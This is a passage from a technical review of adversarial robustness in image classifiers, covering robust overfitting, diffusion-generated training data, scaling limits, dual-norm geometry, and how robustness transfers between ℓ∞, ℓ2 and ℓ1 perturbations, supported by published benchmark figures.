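Hou and Liu write that their conditional network matches or surpasses the best fixed-radius model at every radius under all their attacks, but their own AutoAttack results contradict this. With WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 13 points lower than the fixed-radius model's (24.47% against 37.51%), although it was ahead under PGD. A drop of 20 points or more between PGD and AutoAttack suggests that part of the apparent gain comes from gradient masking. On Tiny-ImageNet, the network falls short even under PGD, with 21.82% at 8/255 against 39.61% for the matched model using WideResNet-28-10, and 34.01% against 36.76% using ResNet-18.

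The classifier needs ε as an input when it is in use, but an attacker has no reason to disclose the radius. The network reaches 93.85% clean accuracy only with an input of 0, and 45.16% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 only with an input of 8/255. If the operator always enters 8/255, clean accuracy falls to 87.44%, which is 3.4 points above the fixed 8/255 model. If the operator always enters 0, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 falls to 11.68%. A detector could choose the input automatically, but an attacker could target the detector too. Hou and Liu leave estimating an unknown radius to future work.

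When the true radius is known but was absent from training, rounding it up works reasonably well. For attacks at 5, 6 and 7/255, Hou and Liu entered 8/255 as the radius and measured PGD accuracies of 64.04%, 57.63% and 51.35%, compared with 60.05%, 54.47% and 48.70% for the fixed 8/255 model.

### Perturbations that change the true class

No training method can make a classifier robust at every radius. Suppose two images of different classes differ by at most 2ε in every value. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, and since a classifier gives it only one label, an attacker can cause an error on at least one of the two. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey square, because each value lies between 0 and 1 and can be moved to 0.5. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so no classifier can have a true robust accuracy above 10% at that radius.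 Training at that radius also fails, because a network can reach the lowest possible worst-case loss, log 10 (about 2.30), by assigning each class a probability of 10% whatever the image shows.

On CIFAR-10, perturbations within the usual radius of 8/255 change the class that people see in some images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed three members of their team and GPT-4 the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the human raters chose the same wrong class as the network, often because the perturbation had produced a recognisable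 object of that class. The rest showed no clear object.

The raters also labelled the unaltered versions, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked ones, so the difficulty of reading 32×32 photographs does not fully explain their errors. For some of these images, the benchmark therefore counts an answer as an error even though people would give the same answer. Three raters from one team are a small sample, however.

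### Robust overfitting

Most errors at 8/255 have other causes, and one of them is a shortage of training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust accuracy on the test images throughout training. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then declined to 48.6% while the loss on the attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

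| Dataset and perturbation set | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

In this failure, the training attack still finds harmful changes, and the network learns to withstand them on the training images without becoming more robust on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, the attack stops finding such changes.

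The remedy that needs the least computation is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the best point in training. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to find that point and came within 0.2 percentage points of the best result they could have got by using the test images to choose it. Early stopping also changed how methods compared. TRADES had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, from weights saved before the decline, while plain PGD training, stopped early and tested with the same network design and attack, reached 57.7%. Much of the apparent progress since Mądry and colleagues' recipe had come from stopping training early.

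None of the other usual protections against overfitting did better on its own than early stopping. With a ResNet-18 variant, early stopping gave 53.1% robust accuracy, while training to the end gave 44.8% with a penalty on large weights and 51.2% with random patches cut out of the images. Smoother learning-rate schedules only made the decline more gradual. Larger networks also overfitted, but both their best and their final results were better. The only large gain came from adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs, with labels from an ordinary classifier, which raised the best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

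Robust overfitting may also have affected Hou and Liu's grid. They trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, as Rice and colleagues did in their CIFAR-10 run. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 reaches 31.29% accuracy under AutoAttack, while RobustBench lists similar networks at 43% to 44% even after one-step training. The differences between radii are probably reliable, but the absolute accuracies are low for the method.

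### Synthetic images from diffusion models

Real photographs that match CIFAR-10 are scarce, so researchers turned to generated ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then produce new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. It can learn from the same 50,000 training photographs as the classifier, so the method needs no additional real data. The classifier then trains on millions of different images instead of repeating 50,000 hundreds of times.

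Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of synthetic images used to train a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. Under 40-step PGD at 8/255, its accuracy was 56.85% after training on real images only, 62.63% when a tenth of the images were synthetic, 73.77% when nine tenths were, and 73.56% when all were. The real images therefore added almost nothing to accuracy once the diffusion model had learned from them. Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping and tested the weights from the end of training, which would have given much lower accuracy under attack if robust overfitting were still severe.

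Huang and colleagues also used the internal signals of a diffusion model, which encode what an image shows while the model removes noise from it. They added a term to the training loss that is lower when the classifier's internal signals for an attacked image resemble the diffusion model's signals for the original image with a little noise added. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed, and the trained classifier runs without it.

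| Synthetic images | Network | Clean accuracy, without → with diffusion features | AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, without → with diffusion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer (ViT-B/2) | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |

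The rows also differ in network and training time, so data does not explain all of the rise from 55.27% to 72.03%. But the second and third rows use the same network, and longer training alone explains little of the difference between them. With 1 million images and no diffusion features, doubling the training to 800 epochs raised robust accuracy only to 63.96%. The diffusion features help most without synthetic images. Their benefit does not come simply from exposure to noisy images. When Huang and colleagues instead took the target signals from a classifier trained on noisy images, robust accuracy with 1 million images fell to 62.62%, lower than with no such target.

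It is less clear why synthetic images work so well. Bartoldson and colleagues found that more realistic images gave better results. But Huang and colleagues suspect that realism may not be the main factor, and point to earlier evidence that diffusion images are easier for classifiers than real ones.

### Progress on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

RobustBench tests both old and new models with AutoAttack, so their results can be compared over time. The first seven rows below come from its list for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. Wu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues published the results in the last two rows themselves, also using AutoAttack.

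| Year | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | 500,000 extra photographs with automatic labels | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | PGD training with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a much larger network | 91.10% | 65.88% |
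| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Large vision transformer with synthetic images (Wu and colleagues) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| 2026 | Smaller vision transformer with diffusion features (Huang and colleagues) | 95.13% | 72.03% |

The best result in the table is Wu and colleagues' 74.97%. The result is not listed on RobustBench, where Bartoldson and colleagues' network still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Most of the gain since 2020 came with additional real or synthetic images and larger networks trained on them.

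Clean accuracy rose as well, so today's most robust models have about the same clean accuracy as Hou and Liu's ordinary ResNet-18. They are still well behind the best ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, for which Bunzel uses a benchmark of 99.44%, the median of the ten best. None of the robust ℓ∞ models on the leaderboard reached the clean accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design, and those with a direct match fell 4.8 to 7.8 points short. Models trained at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lost the least clean accuracy.

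On ImageNet at 4/255, Huang and colleagues started from networks pretrained on other images. Adversarial training alone gave one of them, ConvNeXt-B, 49.40% robust accuracy. Four million synthetic images raised this to 54.34%, and diffusion features raised it to 56.42%, with 76.30% clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a much larger network, which has a billion weights and was trained on a billion images.

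### Scaling and the predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computation could take CIFAR-10 robustness. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss on attacked test images to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, so the formula can estimate results for perfect synthetic data.

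According to the fit, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good, and the 2023 record holder's network was too large for its data. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the record holder's 267 million. More computation produced the 73.71% model.

Predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end 2024 graphics processors. Training the model with 73.71% robust accuracy took a little over 10²¹ operations.

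Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the ceiling to perturbations that change an image's class. They estimated human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling, by assuming that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right and adding the average number that their raters got right among the other 2,629. Without the 727 invalid images, the estimate rises to 96.46%, and the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. They conclude that attacks on benchmarks should produce only images that still fit their labels.

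The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but each has weaknesses. The forecast uses a formula with a constant E built in, and extrapolates it across many orders of magnitude of computation from runs with a single family of networks. The human estimate comes from images altered to mislead one particular network. Attacking a more robust network would produce different images, and the share that changes class could be higher or lower.

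Results since 2024 fit the prediction of slow growth. Wu and colleagues' vision transformers lie outside the family that Bartoldson and colleagues studied, and they use computation more efficiently. ViT-B/2 slightly outperformed the 2023 record holder with a third of the weights. Tripling its training to 6,000 epochs raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%. A larger transformer trained for 10,000 epochs reached 74.97%, only 1.3 points above the 2024 result. Model size may matter more than data for other kinds of change. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on masks, image corruptions and changes of style, and found that attack success fell by 3.2 points with ten times more training data and by 13.4 points with ten times more weights.

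## Why the training distance determines which features a classifier uses

A classifier that is robust at one radius is also robust at every smaller radius under the same distance. It may not be robust under another distance, because some features are easy to change under one distance and hard to change under another. A feature is any quantity that a classifier computes from the input and uses to decide, from the brightness of one pixel to the presence of an ear. In a linear classifier, the features are single input values, and the effect of the training distance can be calculated exactly.

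### Dual norms

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, computes a score w·x + b, with one weight in w for each input value, and answers with the sign of the score. Its margin on an example is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right. A change δ shifts the margin by y(w·δ). Because the score is linear, the steepest PGD step for each distance, taken once at full size ε, is the worst possible change. It lowers the margin by

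- ε Σ|wᵢ| under the ℓ∞ distance,
- ε √(Σwᵢ²) under the ℓ2 distance,
- ε max|wᵢ| under the ℓ1 distance.

In general, by Hölder's inequality, an ℓp change of size ε can lower the margin by up to ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and ‖w‖_q is called the dual norm. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals, and the ℓ2 norm is its own. The smallest change that reaches the decision boundary therefore has size m/‖w‖_q. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies the same duality to networks, with the loss gradient in place of w, but there the result holds only to first order. In the earlier example, the predicted rises in loss of 11, 7 and 6 were the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the gradient (6, −3, 2).

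Relative to its margins, a classifier's weights should therefore have a small ℓ1 norm when it is trained against ℓ∞ changes, and a small ℓ∞ norm when it is trained against ℓ1 changes. For example, with an input of 100 values, classifier A could put a weight of 1 on one value and ignore the rest, while classifier B puts a weight of 0.1 on each value. Both weight vectors have an ℓ2 norm of 1. Suppose both classifiers also have a margin of 0.5 on some example.

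| | ℓ1 norm of w | ℓ∞ norm of w | Margin lost to ℓ∞ change of 0.1 | Margin lost to ℓ2 change of 0.4 | Margin lost to ℓ1 change of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one weight of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | **1** |
| B: 100 weights of 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | **1** | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An attack succeeds when the loss exceeds the margin, as it does for the values in bold. A withstands the ℓ∞ attack but not the ℓ1 attack, and the reverse is true of B. The ℓ2 attack has the same effect on both.

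A compromise is still possible. A classifier with weights of 0.316 on ten values also has an ℓ2 norm of 1, and it loses only 0.316 to either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ1 change. No classifier with that ℓ2 norm can make the larger of the two losses any smaller. Since Σwᵢ² is at most max|wᵢ| · Σ|wᵢ|, the product of the two losses is at least 0.1 × 1, so the larger is at least √0.1, or 0.316. Whether ten values are enough for a margin of 0.5 depends on the data.

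### How training picks the weights

Without an attacker, the logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)). Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write the worst loss under ℓ∞ changes of size ε as

log(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖₁)).

Because the penalty sits inside the exponential, an example whose margin is far larger than ε‖w‖₁ adds almost nothing to the loss, and the penalty acts mainly through examples near the boundary. An ordinary penalty adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the total loss regardless of the margins. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) cites a theorem by Xu and colleagues under which the two coincide for a slightly different problem. The theorem covers support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with a loss that becomes zero once the margin reaches 1. If the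 attacker has one budget to share among all the training examples, and the classes overlap, the worst-case loss is equivalent to the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the dual norm.

An ℓ1 penalty increases by the same amount whichever input a unit of weight is added to, so training concentrates weight on the most useful inputs and sets many others to zero. An ℓ∞ penalty depends only on the size of the largest weight. The other weights can grow to that size without increasing the penalty, so the classifier spreads its reliance over many inputs.

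Feng and Paudice's smallest dataset is enough to see this happen. It has two training points, (0.50, 0.25) and (0.50, 0.50), both with label +1, and the classifier has no constant term b. They prove that gradient descent on the ℓ∞ problem converges to the direction of w with the largest worst-case margin, whatever constant step size it uses, and state that the result extends to the other ℓp distances. For positive weights, the first point has the smaller margin, 0.50w₁ + 0.25w₂. With a radius of 0.25, the directions are:

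| Training | Quantity to maximise, for w of length 1 | Direction of w |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50w₁ + 0.25w₂ | (0.89, 0.45) |
| ℓ∞ changes | 0.25w₁ | (1, 0) |
| ℓ2 changes | 0.50w₁ + 0.25w₂ − 0.25 | (0.89, 0.45) |
| ℓ1 changes | 0.50w₁ + 0.25w₂ − 0.25 max(w₁, w₂) | (0.71, 0.71) |

An ℓ∞ attacker can cancel the first point's second value, so that value no longer helps and training sets its weight to zero. Against an ℓ1 attacker, the best defence is to weight both values equally. Training against ℓ2 perturbations does not change the direction of w, because the penalty is the same for every w of length 1.

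However, the convergence is very slow. On this dataset, the distance between the normalised weights and their limit shrinks in proportion to (ln ln t)/(ln t) after t steps, and this ratio is still about 0.19 after a million steps. Training for a practical number of steps may therefore only partly remove the classifier's reliance on an input.

Demontis and colleagues tested the correspondence on spam emails and malicious PDF files. Their attacker could change only a few words or keywords, which is close to an ℓ1 attack. Among five linear support vector machines with different penalties, the one with an ℓ∞ penalty lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew. The researchers chose the penalties directly and did not generate attacks during training, so the experiment supports the dual-norm argument more than it tests adversarial training.

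Theoretical work has extended the correspondence to more general settings. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) shows that, with enough data, giving inputs different ℓ∞ radii has the same effect as giving their weights different ℓ1 penalties. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, found that when training data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the perturbations grow.

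### One strong feature and many weak ones

The linear examples leave open whether a cleverer classifier could escape the conflict. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data none can. They adapted a model from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the input has two kinds of feature:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
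- Each of the d weak features x₁ to x_d follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

Let d be 10,000 and α be 3, so that η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time, but the sum of all 10,000 does so 99.9% of the time. Two simple classifiers use one kind of feature each:

| Classifier | Unaltered | ℓ∞ change of 0.06 | ℓ2 change of 0.5 | ℓ1 change of 2 |
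|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of x₁ + … + x_d | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Which features are robust depends on the distance. An ℓ∞ change of 0.06 cannot alter the sign of x₀, but it can move the average of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, or the other way round. An ℓ1 change of 2 can turn x₀ from 1 into −1, but applied to the weak features, it moves their sum, which averages 300, by only 2.

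Tsipras and colleagues showed that the training method determines which features the classifier uses. When the weak features are slightly more informative (α of at least 4) and p₀ is at most 97.5%, an ordinary linear support vector machine has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of 2η. Adversarial training makes the classifier use x₀ instead, and both accuracies become p₀. They also proved that there is a tradeoff for any classifier. When p₀ is 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. Adversarial training may lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 because the classifier stops using features that are useful on unaltered images but too easy to change.

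### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 shows that, for this data, any classifier's error rates under ℓ∞ changes of radius 2η and ℓ1 changes of radius 2 average at least 1/2. A classifier that always answers +1 also has an average error rate of 1/2. Union accuracy is never above the average of the two separate accuracies, so it cannot exceed 50%.

The proof compares two attacked inputs. The first has the correct label +1, and the ℓ∞ attacker shifts every weak feature by −2η, so the strong feature still points to +1 but the weak features look like those of class −1. The second has the correct label −1, and the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature x₀, so it points to +1 while the weak features still point to −1. The two attacked inputs have the same distribution but different correct labels, so any classifier's accuracy on one is 100% minus its accuracy on the other.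 The same holds with the labels exchanged, so a classifier's accuracies against these two attacks add up to exactly 100%, and stronger attacks can only lower this sum.

Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations, meaning that no classifier can beat guessing on average against both. More data or a larger network would not help, because the theorem covers every classifier. The argument extends to other pairs of dual distances, but not to ℓ2, because as d grows, the ℓ∞ size of the change that flips all the weak features shrinks towards zero while its ℓ2 size stays at 2α.

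Theorem 2 replaces the ℓ1 attacker with one who slightly rotates or shifts the image. The features now form a grid, and x₀ follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. The weak features are interchangeable, so the only effect of a rotation or shift that matters is where it puts x₀. If the attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions, the average error against rotations or shifts and ℓ∞ changes of 2η is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), which approaches 1/2 as N grows.

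The attacker moves x₀ to a random place among N noisy values, which makes a strong feature pointing to +1 hard to tell from one pointing to −1. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49 positions. A classifier can avoid the problem by ignoring all N positions and using the weak features elsewhere, but an ℓ∞ attacker can then flip those. For α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh found one classifier with under 10% error against ℓ∞ changes and another with under 10% error against rotations and shifts. Any single classifier has an error of at least about 42.5% when averaged over the two attacks.

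### From the model to real images

These theorems do not prove that robustness to several distances is impossible for photographs. The ℓ1 attack in the model completely reverses the one strong feature, which leaves the input ambiguous even to someone who knows the distribution perfectly. But at the usual CIFAR-10 radii, most attacked images remain recognisable to people, so a classifier that withstands both kinds of change may well exist. Tramèr and Boneh accept that their distribution is much simpler than real data, but suggest that current networks rely on superficial statistics that behave like the weak features. When they trained networks on several kinds of perturbation, each kind usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error, much less than the drop to chance accuracy in Theorem 1.

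Some real classifiers show the same division of features. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten fives from sevens. The classifier trained ordinarily gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while the ℓ∞-trained classifier gave those pixels no weight. Ordinary training on only the more informative pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding the other pixels back raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the model predicts.

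It is harder to tell which features a deep network uses. In Tsipras and colleagues' pictures, the input gradients of ordinary networks look like noise, while those of networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations follow edges and outlines. The pictures show that adversarial training changes what the networks respond to, but not that the two distances lead to different features.

Tramèr and Boneh found more direct evidence for this when they inspected an MNIST network that its developers had trained against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. Nearly all the filters in its first layer had tiny weights. The three exceptions each responded to a single pixel, and only when its value exceeded about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, at 0 or 1, so an ℓ∞ attacker can rarely push one across these thresholds. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few black pixels and raise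 them well past 0.3. The network had learned a feature that suits the ℓ∞ distance and this dataset, but wouldn't work on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have many intermediate pixel values.

Later models keep the distinction between strong and weak features but change the details. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses a few high-amplitude features and many low-amplitude ones, which ℓ2 perturbations can erase more easily. The paper describes this mix as an approximation to real features.

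### What one ball guarantees about another

Whatever the data, a classifier that is robust under one distance has some guaranteed robustness under others. The set of all changes up to a given radius is called a ball, and a classifier that is robust to one ball is also robust to any ball inside it, even one measured with a different distance. For an input with d values, a change's ℓ2 length is at least its ℓ∞ size and at most √d times that size. With 3,072 values, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 therefore contains the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.031 and lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74.

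Applied to the usual CIFAR-10 sets, such inequalities give the following guaranteed radii:

| The classifier withstands | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 changes up to 12 | 0.004 | 0.217 | 12 |
| Both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 changes | 0.031 | 0.218 | 12 |

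Perfect ℓ∞ robustness guarantees only a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 radius and less than a three-hundredth of the usual ℓ1 radius. Perfect ℓ1 robustness guarantees a much larger ℓ2 radius, and adding perfect ℓ∞ robustness barely increases that radius.

The last row comes from a formula by Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*. If a classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes up to ε∞ and ℓ1 changes up to ε₁, and neither ball contains the other, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is

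√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1)).

The change with the smallest ℓ2 length on the edge of both balls moves one value by eight brightness steps and the other 3,071 by about one step each. A slightly larger change in the same direction falls outside both balls with an ℓ2 length of 0.22, less than half the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

### The convex hull

A linear classifier that is robust to both balls is also robust to their convex hull. Its decision boundary is flat, so if two altered images lie on the correct side, every image on the straight line between them does too. The convex hull contains every mixture of changes from the two balls, such as half of an ℓ∞ change plus half of an ℓ1 change.

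The dual norms lead to the size of the ℓ2 ball inside the hull. Withstanding both sets requires a margin m of at least ε∞‖w‖₁ and at least ε₁‖w‖∞. Multiplying the two conditions and using the inequality from the 100-value example gives

m² ≥ ε∞ε₁ · ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞ ≥ ε∞ε₁ · ‖w‖₂².

The ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, m/‖w‖₂, is therefore at least √(ε∞ε₁). For an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ1 radius of 12, this bound is 0.61. That is nearly three times the radius that the union of the balls guarantees, and more than the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Croce and Hein's exact formula adds a small correction when ε₁/ε∞ is not a whole number, but it makes almost no difference here.

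Unlike the guarantee from the union, √(ε∞ε₁) does not shrink as the number of input values grows. A linear classifier that is robust at the two extreme distances is also robust at the distances between them, without training on them. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2022) built E-AT on this idea, a training method that uses only ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks.

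### Piecewise linear networks

The units of a ReLU network divide the input space into regions. Within each region, every unit stays either on or off, so the logits are linear functions of the input. Croce and Hein (2019) prove that the hull guarantee holds for such a network, but only within the region around the image. Each radius in the formula becomes the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary or region border. In an ordinary network, the region border may be very close to the image.

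To make the guarantee useful, Croce and Hein added a training penalty, MMR-Universal, that pushes region borders and decision boundaries away from the training images in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distance. With this penalty, they certified 35.4% of CIFAR-10 test images against any change within an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 or an ℓ1 radius of 2. No other training method in their comparison exceeded 2%. These radii are between a sixth and a quarter of the usual ones, and clean accuracy was only 53.0%.

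The guarantee can fail beyond a single region. Tramèr and Boneh proved this with the strong-and-weak-feature data, using α = 2, p₀ of about 97.7%, and radii of 1.5η for ℓ∞ and 3 for ℓ1. A nonlinear classifier that uses only the sign of x₀, which limits the harm from changing x₀, has at most 35% error against the union of the two perturbation sets. But an attacker who combines two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget with one third of the ℓ1 budget can set x₀ to zero and shift the mean of every weak feature to zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so every classifier has at least 50% error.

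Trained networks seem closer to the linear case. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ changes up to 4/255 and ℓ1 changes up to about 7.8. Its accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker could use either kind of change on each image and 58.0% when the attacker could also mix the two. They conclude that mixing makes the attack no stronger, although the network misclassified 31 more of the 1,000 test images. Mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts had a larger effect on another network, lowering accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Their theory predicts this gap, since such mixtures can defeat even a linear classifier that withstands each kind of change alone.

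Croce and Hein (2022) took a ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ changes and trained it for three more epochs with different pairs of radii, keeping √(ε∞ε₁) at about 0.61. The ℓ2 radius guaranteed by the union alone ranged from 0.13, for ℓ∞ 16/255 with ℓ1 6, to 0.44, for ℓ∞ 4/255 with ℓ1 24. The resulting networks nevertheless had similar accuracy at each ℓ2 radius, as the hull argument predicts. However, they all started from the same network, which already had 59.8% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so the shared start may account for part of the similarity.

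The convex hull cannot fully explain the robustness of networks trained from scratch. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, E-AT reached 66.4% accuracy without training on ℓ2 attacks, compared with 68.7% for training on ℓ2 changes directly. But training on ℓ1 changes alone gave 64.9%. An ℓ1 ball is its own convex hull, so even for a linear classifier, robustness within the ball guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ2 radius of 0.217. The network's robustness well beyond that radius must come from the features it learned from photographs, which neither the shapes of the balls nor the dual norms can predict.

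## Transfer between ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 robustness

The geometry of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls guarantees only a little transfer of robustness from one norm to another, but trained networks usually show more transfer than this. How much more depends on the training norm, the attacker's norm and the radii used for each.

### Networks trained on one distance

Croce and Hein (2022) compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one distance each, at the usual radii. They attacked every network at all three radii with the two versions of PGD from AutoAttack:

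| Training changes | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ1 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 83.7% | **48.1%** | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| ℓ2 | 88.2% | 29.8% | **68.6%** | 27.5% | 23.1% |
| ℓ1 | 87.1% | 22.0% | 64.8% | **60.3%** | 22.0% |

They also trained three networks per distance, and the averages are within 2.5 points of these figures.

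Training against one of the three types of attack gives some robustness to the other two, but the amount varies widely. ℓ1 training is a much better substitute for ℓ2 training than the reverse. Against ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ1 network is only 3.8 points behind the ℓ2 network, and the ℓ∞ network is 8.8 points behind. Against ℓ1 attacks, the ℓ2 network is 32.8 points behind the ℓ1 network, and the ℓ∞ network is 52.6 points behind.

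The ℓ∞ network's union accuracy equals its ℓ1 accuracy, so the images that withstood the ℓ1 attack also withstood the other two. The ℓ2 network's union accuracy is 4.4 points below its lowest accuracy under any single attack, because the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks succeed on partly different images.

Croce and Hein repeated the comparison with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, and a different loss and training schedule. Average ℓ1 accuracy after ℓ2 training rose from 25.3% to 36.1%, and average ℓ∞ accuracy after ℓ1 training rose from 22.1% to 30.7%. The ℓ∞-trained networks gained much less. Their average ℓ1 accuracy was still only 9.1%, and their ℓ2 accuracy stayed at 59.7%.

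Training on ℓ∞ perturbations can remove ℓ1 robustness that a network already has, so low ℓ1 accuracy after ℓ∞ training is not due only to the absence of ℓ1 perturbations in training. Croce and Hein took WideResNet-70-16, a very large network trained on ℓ2 perturbations, and trained it on ℓ∞ perturbations for three more epochs. Its ℓ∞ accuracy rose from 43.1% to 58.5%, but its ℓ1 accuracy fell from 34.6% to 11.4%, as we would expect from the dual-norm argument.

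The same happens in the other direction. Three epochs of ℓ1 training raised the ℓ1 accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 from 8.1% to 70.2% and lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy from 65.6% to 33.9%. Its ℓ2 accuracy rose from 66.9% to 74.7%, although neither stage of training used ℓ2 attacks.

### How the radii change the result

Tramèr and Boneh found much better transfer from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ on the same dataset. They used an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and an ℓ1 radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8, for both training and testing:

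| Training changes | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ1 7.8 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |

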